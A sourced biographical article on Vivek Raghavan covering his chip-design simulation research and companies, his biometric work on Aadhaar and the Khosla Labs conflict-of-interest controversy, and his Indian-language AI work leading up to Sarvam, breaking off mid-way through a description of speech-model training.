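# Vivek Raghavan: from chip-design software and Aadhaar to Sarvam AI

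## Circuit research and two chip-design companies, 1989 to 2010

Vivek Raghavan is an Indian engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company Sarvam in August 2023. He spent roughly the first two decades of his career in electronic design automation (EDA), software for designing, simulating and checking computer chips, and co-founded two companies in that field. From 2010 he worked on the biometric system of Aadhaar, the twelve-digit identity number that India links to a person's fingerprints, irises and face. Sarvam builds large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word by training on large amounts of text and can write, translate and answer questions.

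Raghavan studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Delhi and then took a PhD in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Magma's Vivek Raghavan is new MD, India Operations* (2009), a trade-blog notice, lists both degrees without years. The BTech is usually dated to 1989 and the doctorate to 1993, which fits the appearance in 1992 of two papers from his time at Carnegie Mellon. Ronald Rohrer, already well known in circuit simulation, co-authored both papers.

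### Asymptotic waveform evaluation

Both papers concern the wires on a chip. Signals are delayed in the logic gates, which do the switching, and in the wires between them. For years designers could mostly ignore the delay in the wires. As chips shrank, gates sped up more than wires did, and by the mid-2000s wires caused most of the total delay, according to the annual report of Magma Design Automation, which later employed Raghavan (*Form 10-K*, 2005).

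An engineer can model a wire as a long chain of small resistors and capacitors. A conventional simulator solves the whole network at each of many tiny time steps, which is accurate but slow. Asymptotic waveform evaluation (AWE), which Rohrer and Lawrence Pillage published in 1990, avoids the time steps by replacing the large network with a small one that behaves almost identically at the output.

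The method starts from the transfer function H(s), which relates a linear circuit's output to its input at each complex frequency s. Nobody wants to write out H(s) for a network with thousands of elements, so AWE uses only the start of its power series:

H(s) = m₀ + m₁s + m₂s² + m₃s³ + …

The coefficients, called moments, take little computation. The first is the circuit's steady response to a constant input. To get each later moment, the program replaces every capacitor with a current source, sets each source's value from the previous moment, and solves the same resistor network again. Because the network does not change, the program does most of the work only once.

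Next the program picks a small number of poles, q. Each pole is a rate at which some part of the response dies away. A ratio of two polynomials with q poles has 2q free coefficients, and AWE chooses them so that the first 2q moments match the circuit's. Mathematicians call this a Padé approximation. Each pole p contributes a term in e^(pt) to the output. The sum of these terms is the waveform, and the delay can be read from it.

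A small circuit shows all of this. Let a source drive a 1 kilohm resistor into a node with 1 picofarad to ground, and let a second identical stage follow. Resistance times capacitance gives τ = 1 nanosecond, and the exact transfer function is

H(s) = 1 / (1 + 3τs + τ²s²)

With time measured in units of τ, the moments are 1, −3, 8 and −21. A one-pole fit uses the first two and gives 1/(1 + 3τs). If the input jumps from 0 to 1, the approximate output rises as 1 − e^(−t/3τ) and reaches 0.5 at 3τ ln 2, or 2.08 ns. This is within 7% of the true figure, 2.22 ns.

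With two poles the denominator becomes 1 + b₁s + b₂s², still in units of τ, and the third and fourth moments supply two equations:

8 − 3b₁ + b₂ = 0

−21 + 8b₁ − 3b₂ = 0

The solution is b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1, which is the original circuit. The fit is exact because the circuit has only two poles to find. They sit at −0.382/τ and −2.618/τ, and the output is

v(t) = 1 − 1.171e^(−0.382t/τ) + 0.171e^(−2.618t/τ)

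By the time the output reaches one half, the second exponential contributes about 0.0005. This is why the method works well on real wiring. A net with thousands of poles usually has only a few slow enough to matter, and the method finds those from the low-order moments. A known weakness is that, with too many poles, the approximation can include one whose response grows with time, even though the circuit is stable.

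In *PLAWE*, a doctoral thesis from Bilkent University in Turkey, Topçu (1994) put AWE's gain over traditional simulators at two or three orders of magnitude on large linear circuits. Topçu also noted that AWE handles only linear circuits. Transistors and diodes are not linear, so AWE alone can analyse a chip's wires but not the gates that drive them.

### AWESpice, and who wrote SPICE

Raghavan's way round that limit was a simulator, presented in *AWESpice* (Raghavan, Bracken and Rohrer, 1992), that splits an ordinary nonlinear circuit into its linear wiring and the rest. AWE reduces each piece of wiring to a macromodel, a compact description of the current at every terminal given the voltages at all of them. A modified version of SPICE, the standard program for simulating circuits transistor by transistor, then simulates the rest of the circuit with the macromodels in place of the wires.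 This keeps the accuracy of SPICE's transistor models while removing thousands of resistors and capacitors from the time-stepping. The abstract describes the cut in computing time as significant but gives no figure.

In November of that year, Bracken, Raghavan and Rohrer (1992) published a longer journal paper, *Interconnect simulation with asymptotic waveform evaluation (AWE)*. It showed how to compute the moments of a circuit that has been cut into partitions, including partitions where resistance and capacitance are spread continuously along a line. For coupled lines that lose energy as the signal travels, they combined AWE with the method of characteristics, which follows a signal as a wave moving down the line. A few decaying exponentials approximate a pure delay poorly, because nothing happens at the far end until the wave arrives, so it helps to handle the travel time separately.

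Other groups were working on the same problem. Topçu kept AWE for the entire circuit and approximated each transistor by straight-line segments. The first version lost accuracy, so the second returned to SPICE's device models. Topçu thanks a Murat Alaybeyi for helping write the core of the program. A man of that name co-founded a company with Raghavan eight years later.

Laurence Nagel and others wrote SPICE at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s under Donald Pederson, well over a decade before Raghavan took his first degree. Peak XV, a venture capital firm that later invested in Sarvam, has wrongly credited Raghavan with designing it, probably because somebody shortened "AWESpice" to "SPICE". Raghavan is connected to SPICE's origins through Rohrer, who taught the Berkeley class that produced its forerunner, CANCER. As a doctoral student, Raghavan was first author of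 a paper whose method made SPICE much faster on circuits dominated by wiring.

### Performance Signal Integrity

The fullest account of what came next is *EDAC "Crossing the Chasm" with John Lee* (McLellan, 2015), a second-hand report of a public interview with Lee, another of Rohrer's students and later Raghavan's co-founder. Lee had not finished his PhD when Rohrer proposed that they start a company. That company, Performance Signal Integrity (PSI), had four graduate students and four products, which simulated such things as the ground planes that carry return current under a circuit.

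Looking back, Lee thought they had been ten years early and called PSI a technology company with no business plan. PSI had no way to do extraction, the step that measures a finished chip layout and calculates the resistance and capacitance of every wire. Without those values, a customer with a real chip had nothing to feed into the simulator.

McLellan does not name the four students. The source for Raghavan being one of the founders is an entry in a financial database, Zonebourse's *Vivek Raghavan*, which dates the company to 1993. The entry may be unreliable, because it lists the buyer as Amphion Semiconductor, on 9 May 1994, for $1.98 million. McLellan thinks, but is not certain, that PSI was formally bought by Integrated Silicon Systems (ISS) of North Carolina, a second company connected with Rohrer. ISS was working on layout checking and had begun work on extraction, which PSI lacked.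 Lee moved to ISS.

Two pieces of evidence favour ISS. In 2004 a Magma executive told analysts that Raghavan's team had built tools at ISS before moving to its next employer. Amphion, a Belfast firm, once traded as Integrated Silicon Systems Ltd, so the database entry seems to have the right name but the wrong company. The date and price may still be those of the actual sale, but no filing confirms them.

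Avant!, a fast-growing and combative EDA company in California, then bought ISS. Raghavan held senior engineering management posts at Avant! and later at Synopsys, which announced its purchase of Avant! in late 2001 and completed it in 2002. The 2009 notice of his appointment credits him with products in physical design and in parasitic extraction ("parasitic" refers to unwanted resistance and capacitance in a circuit). McLellan's interview describes some of the extraction work at Avant!. The company was losing every benchmark to a rival called Simplex, so Lee's manager had him take two or three of the best engineers and turn down nearly everything customers wanted. They worked on whole digital chips for one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, and ignored the analog market. There is no record of whether Raghavan was one of those engineers.

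### Mojave and design rule checking

Raghavan, Lee and Alaybeyi set up Mojave in 2002, with Raghavan as chief executive. Magma Design Automation's *Magma to Acquire Mojave* (2004) names all three as co-founders. Zonebourse lists "Casey Jones" instead of Lee, which is another reason to use that database cautiously.

Mojave was incorporated on 19 August 2002, according to the audited accounts in its *Index to Financial Statements of Mojave, Inc* (2004). That autumn it sold $1.8 million of preferred stock at 30.8 cents a share, which valued the whole company at about $6 million. By the end of 2003 it had no significant revenue, had lost a total of $1.1 million and had just under $1.1 million in the bank. The investors included Andrew Yang, who had been Lee's manager at Avant!, and Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. According to McLellan, they liked the team and did not wait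 for a product plan. The founders were careful to bring nothing from earlier jobs, not even customer lists. Lee had been at Avant! when the FBI raided its offices, and he thought a lawsuit would kill a start-up.

Mojave's product was for design rule checking (DRC). A finished chip layout is a stack of drawings, one for each layer of material, made up of a huge number of polygons. The factory supplies rules for these shapes, such as the minimum width of a wire, the minimum gap between two wires, and how far inside the surrounding metal a contact must sit. If a layout breaks a rule, the chip may short out or fail to print. Rajeev Madhavan, Magma's chief executive, put the cost of making the masks at half a million to a million dollars, so nobody orders them without a clean check.

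Most rules are local. Whether two edges are too close together, for example, depends only on what lies within a fraction of a micron of them. A program can therefore cut the layout into tiles, give each tile a margin as wide as the longest distance any of these rules covers, and send the tiles to separate machines. It can also give different rules to different machines. The Mojave team noticed early that PCs running Linux had become very cheap and that DRC looked like an ideal way to use a lot of them.

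Lee later called that view true but naive. Some checks follow a connection across the whole chip, and many rules share intermediate results, so part of the job is hard to split. If even 5% of the work has to run on one machine, using a hundred machines makes the whole job only about 17 times faster. Magma nevertheless stated in its 2005 annual report that the product, by then called Quartz DRC, could use up to 100 Linux machines and that doubling the processors doubled the speed. It said that competing tools typically ran on fewer than four processors. It described its own technique as fine-grain parallelism and gave few details.

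The published test results come from Magma Design Automation's launch announcement, *Magma Introduces Quartz DRC* (2005). Every design in the trial finished in under two hours, and peak memory use was as low as a tenth of that of competing tools. A vice president at NVIDIA reported turnaround up to 20 times faster than with NVIDIA's existing checker. A manager at Broadcom called the first results promising. TSMC said it had tested accuracy with the procedures it used for every DRC tool.

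These are customers' statements in a vendor's press release, which does not give the number of machines on either side of the NVIDIA comparison. Going from four processors to a hundred is a 25-fold increase in hardware, so a 20-fold speed-up could come almost entirely from using more computers. That would still have been useful to NVIDIA, which already owned the machines, but a rival could have matched it by learning to use more computers too.

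Lee said in 2015 that the published speeds had a four-minute-mile effect, with competitors soon reaching them once everyone knew they were possible. The growing number of factory rules with each generation of chips also helped the older tools. With so many rules to check, a vendor could run each one on its own cheap server and get most of the benefit without inventing a new algorithm. Lee estimated that Mojave's lead lasted no more than 18 months.

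Compatibility was perhaps a bigger problem for the tool than speed. Mentor Graphics' Calibre was the dominant checker, and chip factories wrote their rule files only for it. A friend in the industry had warned the founders that they had no chance without Calibre compatibility, but they did not listen and had to write the rule files themselves. Customers were hard to win without official rules, which the factories saw no reason to write for a tool with no customers. Magma could not easily pay for a long campaign either. Magma Design Automation's *Form 10-K/A* (2006) records a net loss of $20.9 million for the year to April 2006, after $8.6 million the year before.

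### The sale to Magma

Magma announced the purchase in February 2004, when Mojave was 18 months old and had eight to ten staff. On a call the next morning, analysts asked what exactly Magma was buying (Magma Design Automation, *Transcript of conference call on Magma's Acquisition of Mojave*, 2004). Mojave had no product yet, not even a test version. One analyst recalled that the founders had advertised their plan as a "Calibre Killer" and asked whether it was a design rule checker. Madhavan would not call it one. He described combining checking, manufacturing and layout in a single flow, and predicted that Calibre would continue to dominate the traditional market. Magma was then a sales partner of Mentor Graphics, Calibre's maker, which may explain his caution. The first product to come from the purchase was a design rule checker, Quartz DRC. Madhavan had promised a product in production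 by the end of 2004, and it went on sale in 2005.

Magma Design Automation paid $24.2 million at closing on 29 April 2004, with $12.4 million in cash and the rest in 607,554 of its own shares. It agreed to pay up to $115 million more, half in cash and half in stock, depending on orders for the product up to 31 March 2009. Greg Walker, Magma's finance chief, called this almost a "double trigger" because orders would count only after the team had reached technical milestones. The arrangement put much of the risk on the sellers. Raghavan was their point of contact, listed as "Representative" in the merger agreement that Magma filed.

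The $140 million that Zonebourse gives as the price is therefore the most that Magma could have paid. By 31 March 2005 Magma had paid only the first instalment, because the team had reached none of the milestones. A year later, after the launch, it had paid or set aside another $29.6 million, about a quarter of the $115 million possible in later payments. Some of that depended on former Mojave employees staying in their jobs. This brought the total to $53.8 million by April 2006. The order period still had three years to run, so the final sum may have been higher, but the full $115 million seems unlikely because the lead faded within 18 months.

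Even the lower figure was a very good return on $1.8 million of outside money. Much of what Magma bought was the team. Madhavan told the analysts that EDA "is all about technologists", and Magma treated the Mojave product still under development as only 12.4% complete in its accounts.

Raghavan joined Magma through this sale, but the similar surnames make it easy to mistake him for its co-founder, Madhavan. Madhavan helped found the company in 1997 and ran it until Synopsys bought it in 2012, according to his biography in UCLA Samueli's *Dean's Executive Board Member*. He had earlier co-founded and led Ambit Design Systems, which Cadence bought in 1998.

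At Magma, Raghavan became vice president of the custom design business unit and managed the physical verification products, which had grown out of Mojave. Lee left in 2009. That June, Magma made Raghavan managing director of its operations in India. Nearly 30% of the company's employees worked there, in Bangalore, Mumbai and Noida. Raghavan kept his product role and reported to Roy Jewell, the company's president. In a statement, Madhavan described Raghavan as already one of Magma's senior managers in India, so he had evidently moved back before the promotion. In 2010 Raghavan began work at the Unique Identification Authority of India, the government body that runs Aadhaar.

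## Aadhaar and the Khosla Labs dispute, 2010 to 2022

UIDAI's task was to give every resident of India exactly one number. An estimated 400 million people had no identity document of their own when the programme began in 2009, according to Raghavan, Jain and Varma's *India Stack* (2019). Reaching them all was a huge job, but preventing anyone from getting a second number, and with it a second claim to the same benefits, was harder. India could not trace identity documents back to reliable birth certificates, as some other countries can, so UIDAI decided to tell people apart by their physical features.

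### Enrolment and deduplication

Much of the case for using both fingerprints and irises had been made before Raghavan arrived in October 2010. In December 2009 a committee warned UIDAI that fingerprints alone might not work in a country with so many manual labourers, and urged it to consider irises too. Between March and June 2010 field teams in rural Andhra Pradesh, Karnataka and Bihar enrolled about 75,000 people. Three weeks later they enrolled 60,000 of them again, which gave the matching software known duplicates to find. In an analysis of 40,000 people, ten fingerprints and two irises together were more than ten times as accurate as either alone, according to UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* (2012).

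An operator, often from a private agency paid for each successful enrolment, first types in a person's name, address, sex and date of birth. The operator then captures ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph of the face. In the field trial this took a little over three minutes. The software checks the quality of the images immediately, so the operator can retake a bad one, and encrypts the record.

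At UIDAI's central repository, a program first searches for people with the same personal details. It then compares the new biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled, a step called deduplication. If nothing matches, UIDAI issues a number. If there is a match, a human reviewer decides whether the two records belong to one person.

By the end of 2011 UIDAI had issued about 100 million Aadhaar numbers and could process up to a million enrolments a day. Comparing a million new people with the 100 million already enrolled takes 100 trillion comparisons, the daily figure UIDAI gave.

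The system can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive flags a new person as a duplicate, and a false negative lets a real duplicate through. On a database of 84 million people, UIDAI measured a false positive rate of 0.057% and a false negative rate of 0.035%. At a million enrolments a day, the first rate gives

1,000,000 × 0.00057 = 570 people wrongly flagged each day

UIDAI estimated that 0.5% of enrolments were real duplicates, or 5,000 a day. The system would miss about two of those each day, and about 2,100 by the time all 1.2 billion residents had enrolled.

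About one in ten of the roughly 5,570 flags each day would be wrong. UIDAI said that its staff needed to review only those 570, but nobody can pick them out without a further check. Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* reported that 99.94% of the duplicates the system returned were correct, which confuses the share of newcomers wrongly flagged with the share of flags that are wrong.

UIDAI also reported a failure-to-enrol rate of zero, but this reflected its policy. About 0.14% of people had no usable biometrics, and staff checked them by hand using their personal details.

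### Mathews and the growing database

The figure of 570 holds for a database of 84 million. Hans Varghese Mathews of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, asked what would happen at full size. Mathews (2016), in *Flaws in the UIDAI Process*, published in Economic and Political Weekly, started from the chance that two different people's biometrics match. Call it ξ. A newcomer compared with n people avoids every false match with probability (1 − ξ)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

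ρ(n) = 1 − (1 − ξ)ⁿ ≈ nξ

The approximation is good as long as nξ is small. From UIDAI's figures, ξ is 0.00057 divided by 84 million, or about 6.8 × 10⁻¹². With 1.2 billion people enrolled, nξ is about 0.0081, or one person in 123. Mathews, using data from an early UIDAI experiment, arrived at one in 121 and called it far too high. At one in 123, a million enrolments a day would produce about 8,100 false flags daily. Over the whole enrolment of 1.2 billion people, the formula gives nearly 5 million false flags, against about 700,000 if the rate had stayed at 0.057%.

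The formula assumes that UIDAI never changes how close two records must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real duplicates. In March 2016 the journal printed UIDAI's reply, *Erring on Aadhaar*, which accused Mathews of "serious mathematical errors" and said that the problem did not exist. UIDAI argued in part that the trade-off curve flattens as more fingers and irises go into each comparison. If so, a stricter threshold would miss few additional duplicates. UIDAI also relied on its human reviewers to correct false flags.

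Mathews answered in *A request for specifics* that UIDAI had not identified any of the supposed errors. Prakash (2016), writing for the same research organisation, found "glaring errors" in UIDAI's own reply. Another colleague pointed out in Frontline that UIDAI had offered no projection of its own.

The reply appeared under UIDAI's name, with no individual author named. Raghavan was its biometric architect at the time and may have contributed to the reply, but nothing published shows that he did.

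Mathews had the stronger argument on the arithmetic. False matches must rise with the size of the database unless something else changes, and UIDAI gave no figures showing how far a stricter threshold had offset this. But UIDAI was right that a false match does not by itself deny anyone a number, because a reviewer looks at the case first. The reviewers' error rate is unknown. The Sunday Guardian reported that UIDAI, answering an information request, had admitted that nobody had ever audited the database or the deduplication process.

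### Authentication

Checking an identity later is a much easier computing problem, because the person supplies their Aadhaar number and the system compares their fingerprint with one stored record instead of a billion.

A bank or ration shop takes a person's Aadhaar number along with a fingerprint, an iris scan, some personal details or a one-time password sent to their phone. An authentication user agency, which holds a UIDAI licence to verify identities, sends the request through a second licensed company connected to the central repository. The answer is yes or no, but agencies with a "know your customer" licence can also receive details such as name and address if the person consents.

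False rejections are the errors that hurt people here. *The New Oil* (2018), an investigation in the magazine The Caravan, described multiple reports of poor people losing food aid because the network was down or because age or manual work had worn away their fingerprints. Some of the reports linked the refusals to starvation deaths.

### Raghavan's part, and his pay

The best documentary evidence of Raghavan's contribution is an acknowledgement in UIDAI's *Aadhaar Technology & Architecture* (2014), which thanks him, Srikanth Nadhamuni, Pramod Varma and Sanjay Jain for writing the white papers that explained the system.

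Profiles credit him with much more. India Speakers Bureau's *Dr Vivek Raghavan*, a promotional page, says that he was responsible for the "design, implementation and scale out" of the whole technology platform and pioneered the use of AI there to detect identity fraud. NDTV's *India's Sarvam AI Is All The Rage* uses nearly the same wording and cites his LinkedIn profile, so the two accounts probably share a source. Varma was UIDAI's chief system architect from the start, and outside experts such as Anil Jain and James Wayman helped with the biometric design. Raghavan's title of biometric architect is therefore a safer description of his role than the claim that he was responsible for the whole platform.

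Sources differ on how long Raghavan was a volunteer at UIDAI. According to LinkedIn, he volunteered for 11 years and 8 months, including his time as chief product manager and biometric architect from July 2013 to February 2022. The Indian Express newspaper checked UIDAI's website in 2017. According to India TV's summary of its findings, *Former, current UIDAI officials part of private firms that use Aadhaar services*, the website listed him as a volunteer only from October 2010 to June 2013. After that, it listed him as chief product manager, on a sabbatical "with UIDAI" due to run until the end of February 2018.

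The Quint's *UIDAI Execs Raking In Profits From Aadhaar Rollout* took this to mean that he was on leave from UIDAI. But under UIDAI's *Guidelines for recruitment of personnel on Sabbatical/Secondment* (2011), a person on sabbatical is on leave from another employer to work at UIDAI. That employer, the "parent organisation", pays the salary, and UIDAI pays nothing. UIDAI does not pay volunteers either, and its *Guidelines for recruitment of Volunteers* (2011) allow them to hold job titles.

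UIDAI almost certainly did not pay Raghavan a salary as chief product manager. "Volunteer" is fair in that sense, but it leaves out the possibility that someone else was paying him. UIDAI treated volunteers and people on sabbatical as separate categories, and a sabbatical implies an employer. No known document names an employer for him or records a salary.

He also stayed at UIDAI past the end date on his LinkedIn profile. UIDAI's *Volunteers/Sabbatical* page lists him as a volunteer technology adviser whose term ran to 22 February 2025, a year and a half after he co-founded Sarvam. In October 2025 UIDAI appointed him to an expert committee on Aadhaar's future technology, The Tribune reported in *Aadhaar set for major upgrade, expert committee constituted to provide strategic direction* (2025).

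### Khosla Labs

Raghavan, Nadhamuni and Jain founded Khosla Labs, a start-up incubator in Bengaluru, in September 2012. Its chairman was the American investor Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Khosla explained his interest on a 2013 panel with Nandan Nilekani, then UIDAI's chairman, saying that the founders were talented and knew the Aadhaar system, and that there had "got to be a bunch of opportunities around Aadhaar".

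One of those opportunities was Aadhaar Bridge, which Khosla Labs launched in March 2015. It let a company add Aadhaar checks to its own software without getting a government licence, because Khosla Labs already had one. Clients paid a set-up fee and then a monthly fee, according to Biometric Update's *Report claims UIDAI executives part of private firms profiting from Aadhaar*. By 2017 it had more than 250 clients, including Samsung and the taxi company Ola. UIDAI issued the licence and, as AI Now Institute's *Regulating Biometrics* (2023) points out, both ran and regulated the Aadhaar system.

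The Indian Express report of 2017 set the founders' two careers side by side. These are the dates as India TV, The Quint and The Caravan give them:

| | At UIDAI | At Khosla Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | Chief product manager, 2010 to 2012 | Entrepreneur in residence, 2012 to 2015 |
| Nadhamuni | Head of technology, 2009 to September 2012 | Chief executive from September 2012 |
| Raghavan | Volunteer from October 2010, chief product manager from July 2013 | Entrepreneur in residence, 2012 to June 2013; director until September 2016 |

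Raghavan's LinkedIn profile gave June 2013 as the date he left Khosla Labs, but the company's filings showed that he remained a director for three more years.

Arun Maira, a former member of the Planning Commission, under which the government had set up UIDAI, said such links raised a conflict of interest. He thought private companies should be consulted, but their people should not be developing the regulations. The report also connected Raghavan with AngelPrime, a venture capital fund that in June 2015 announced an event to introduce software developers to Aadhaar. Another of its backers, Balaji Parthasarathy, replied that UIDAI volunteers had no information that was not on the public website.

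Neither Raghavan nor Jain answered the newspaper's questions. UIDAI's spokesman, Vikash Shukla, said only that anyone who met the legal conditions could use the authentication platform. Nadhamuni said Khosla Labs had applied for its licence like everyone else and had started the service "about two and a half years after we had quit UIDAI". Saranya Gopinath, the company's general counsel, gave The Caravan the same defence and named Raghavan among those who had quit. She added that UIDAI had licensed about a hundred agencies before Khosla Labs.

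Jain answered later in an interview with Asia Times. He said he saw no conflict in "my sequential employments at the UIDAI and Khosla Labs", and that about three years had passed between his leaving UIDAI and the launch of Aadhaar Bridge. He added that UIDAI had made clear that it gave the company no special access.

The dates support Jain's defence and broadly support Nadhamuni's, although Nadhamuni still described himself in 2017 as an adviser to UIDAI. They do not support Raghavan's case, and Gopinath's statement was wrong about him, because he never left UIDAI. For just over three years he was both UIDAI's chief product manager and a director of a company that built products on Aadhaar. During the last 18 months of that time, the company was selling Aadhaar checks under a UIDAI licence.

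Holding both posts does not prove favouritism. By August 2017 Khosla Labs was one of 308 licensed agencies. The only specific claim of early access came from an anonymous founder of a payments company, who told the news site The Ken that Khosla Labs was the first to get Aadhaar's programming interfaces. That claim is hard to reconcile with a hundred earlier licences, but most licensees were government bodies, banks, insurers and telephone companies, so Khosla Labs may have been early among start-ups.

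UIDAI's own rules provide a better test. They required a person on sabbatical to disclose any likely conflict between UIDAI and the parent organisation, and required UIDAI to keep that person away from decisions on the matter. UIDAI was also supposed to satisfy itself that the applicant had no conflict with any other work, paid or unpaid. If Raghavan declared his directorship and took no part in licensing, he may have complied. Neither he nor UIDAI has published anything to show this, and Shukla's answer did not address it. It is also unclear how much money he stood to make, because a Mauritius company, also called Khosla Labs, held 99.9% of the Indian one, and the press reports do not identify the Mauritius company's owners.

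Nitin Pai, who directed the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, mainly blamed the government. He told The Caravan that Aadhaar was the first big government project to bring in people from the private sector to design it, and that the rules on what they could do afterwards were unclear. That explanation is reasonable for people who had left UIDAI, but it excuses Raghavan less, because the conflict-of-interest rules for people still at UIDAI had been in writing since 2011.

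### The 2018 judgment

Aadhaar Bridge soon came up in the Supreme Court, where five judges were hearing challenges to the whole programme. In February 2018 Gopal Subramanium, a lawyer for the challengers, called the service "highly shocking" and said it let anybody use the stored data. Bhar reported in *Aadhaar Bridge* that Justice D. Y. Chandrachud asked whether the Aadhaar Act authorised such access. Subramanium had overstated the danger, since a basic check returns only yes or no. Nadhamuni told Bhar that UIDAI did not share biometric data with anybody.

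Khosla Labs and four other private parties had already asked to join the case. They told the court that their businesses had "developed entirely as a result of the introduction of the Aadhaar system". Raghavan was no longer a director by then.

In September 2018 the court upheld Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax, but struck down the part of Section 57 of the Aadhaar Act that let private companies verify people's identity based only on a contract. This removed the legal basis for much of what Aadhaar Bridge sold. Biometric Update's *Indian government responds to Supreme Court ruling with Aadhaar rule clarifications* reported that even UIDAI's chief executive was unsure whether customers could still volunteer an Aadhaar number to a bank or phone company, and was seeking legal advice.

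Jain thought the judgment required a specific law for each use but did not ban private use. Later events largely supported his reading. In 2019 Parliament amended the Act to let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar for customers who choose it. The government later proposed to widen private access further, and the retired Supreme Court judge B. N. Srikrishna warned that this might breach the 2018 judgment. The Wire's *Govt's Plan to Let Private Companies Access Aadhaar Data* covers both sides.

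### India Stack as a public good

Raghavan made the case for the system in the 2019 article with Jain and Varma in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. The Caravan lists all three authors among the volunteers of iSPIRT, the industry think tank that promotes India Stack, a set of open standards and programming interfaces for proving identity, making payments, signing documents and sharing data.

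The article begins with waste in Indian welfare programmes, where estimates of losses ran from 10% to 60%. Of the subsidised kerosene, 41% disappeared before reaching households. Checking a new customer's papers also cost private firms too much for poor customers to be worth serving. Shared digital infrastructure reduces both the welfare losses and the cost of these checks by removing paper, cash and the need to turn up in person. Raghavan, Jain and Varma put the cost of an Aadhaar enrolment at under a dollar and of an authentication at about one cent.

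They compare India Stack to the internet, which succeeded because its founders did not limit what others could build on it. Each component should do one job, collect little data and work with any supplier's equipment. Governments and companies can then combine the components in ways the designers never planned. Their main example besides Aadhaar is the Unified Payments Interface, which moves money between accounts at different banks and was handling more than 800 million transactions a month.

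On this view, Khosla Labs is the kind of business the designers hoped for. The article does not mention the company or discuss what should happen when a designer also sits on the board of such a business. Its section on criticism says it has no room to address every objection, and lists improvements that UIDAI made under public pressure, such as temporary numbers that hide the real one and face matching for people with worn fingerprints. The article describes the court cases as democracy working as it should.

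Some of the paper's assurances are too strong. It states that biometric data "cannot leave" the central repository in any circumstance. But a lawyer for the state of Gujarat had told the Supreme Court in 2018 that a state database held biometric data until shortly after the Aadhaar Act passed in 2016, so copies had existed elsewhere. The paper also states that exception procedures ensure that 100% of residents can authenticate. Like the zero failure rate for enrolment, this figure describes a policy, which was not followed when people were turned away from ration shops.

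Raghavan did other volunteer work in these years, according mainly to his own profile. He worked on AI models to detect fraud in the goods and services tax, advised the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the payments interface, and was chief technology officer of Team Indus, an Indian entrant in Google's competition to land a private spacecraft on the Moon. The competition ended in 2018 without a winner.

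## Language technology and the founding of Sarvam, up to 2024

Raghavan began working on AI for Indian languages while he was still at UIDAI. About 97% of Indians have one of the constitution's 22 scheduled languages as their first language. *IndicTrans2* (Gala, Chitale and colleagues, 2023), a paper Raghavan co-authored, reported that no translation system, free or commercial, yet covered all 22.

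### Why AI served these languages badly

The main problem was a lack of data. A translation system learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but for seven of the 22 languages nobody had compiled a set of human translations. The field's best-known annual competition had included only four Indian languages in 16 years. Ordinary text was scarce too. Peak XV's *Sarvam’s Mission to Build a UPI for AI* (2023), a blog post by one of Sarvam's investors, says Indian-language text makes up less than 1% of the training data of leading global models.

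Speech recognition needs recordings, preferably with transcripts, and few were openly available. In 2021, a team funded by EkStep, an Indian non-profit, collected what recordings it could, which came to 4,564 hours of Hindi but less than seven hours of Santali, a language with millions of speakers.

Tokenisers, which cut text into pieces called tokens for a language model to process, added to the cost. Most are made by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most common adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is nearly all English, nearly all the new tokens will be for English too. "Hello" is usually one token. The Hindi greeting नमस्ते (namaste) is encoded as six characters of three bytes each, so it would take 18 tokens if the tokeniser had learned none for the script, and six if it had learned only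 whole characters.

AI companies charge by the token. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, imagined a customer service bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o, $2.50 per million tokens in and $10 per million out, the monthly bill is

80 × $2.50 + 40 × $10 = $600

The same chats take 1.57 times as many tokens in Hindi, so they cost about $940. In Odia they take 5.01 times as many and cost about $3,000. The gap was much wider when Raghavan started Sarvam. At the same prices, the Hindi chats would cost about $2,900 with the older GPT-4 tokeniser. Extra tokens also slow down answers and reduce how much text a model can handle at once.

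The choice of model can still affect cost more than the tokeniser does. Arimbur and colleagues found that running the bot in Marathi on one of DeepSeek's cheap models would cost less than half as much as running it in English on GPT-4o, even though the DeepSeek model needs three times as many tokens for Marathi as for English.

### EkStep, AI4Bharat and Bhashini

The EkStep Foundation builds open technology for learning and language, with money from Nandan Nilekani, UIDAI's first chairman, and Rohini Nilekani. Raghavan was its chief AI evangelist, according to a 2024 speaker page for the Cypher conference. The page gives no dates, but his papers list an EkStep affiliation starting in 2021. A footnote in the journal version of *IndicTrans2* says he did his work on it while at EkStep and AI4Bharat, so he had probably left both by the time that version came out.

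AI4Bharat is a research group at IIT Madras that builds open datasets and models for Indian languages. Raghavan was its chief mentor and also advised Bhashini, the government's language programme, according to his undated biography for Semicon India. A 2025 honorary-degree citation from TDU, a university in Bengaluru, mentions both roles and credits him with contributions to SUVAS, the Supreme Court's translation software, but gives no details.

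Bhashini began in 2022, NDTV reported. It supplies translation and speech services that other public platforms can use, much as they use Aadhaar or digital payments. More than 70 research groups, organised into consortia, worked on its 13 research projects. No single institution had all the engineers, linguists and grammarians the work needed, according to IIIT Hyderabad.

Bhashini and EkStep both funded AI4Bharat's translation work, and *IndicVoices* (2024), the paper on its later speech dataset, also thanks them. If Raghavan held his roles at all three organisations at the same time, he was mentoring AI4Bharat while working for one of its funders and advising another.

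He is a named author of four language-technology papers from these years. In each case other people led the research.

### The speech papers

To work around the shortage of transcripts, Gupta, Chadha and colleagues (*CLSRIL-23*, 2021) collected about 9,800 hours of audio in 23 languages, including Indian English. They trained a model on it using wav2vec 2.0, an existing method that learns from audio alone.

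The method first turns the waveform into a sequence of short sound units and hides some of them. For each hidden position t, a second network computes a vector c from the surrounding sound. It then has to pick out the true unit q from a set of wrong ones. Training reduces the loss

L = −log [ exp(sim(c, q)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′)/κ) ]

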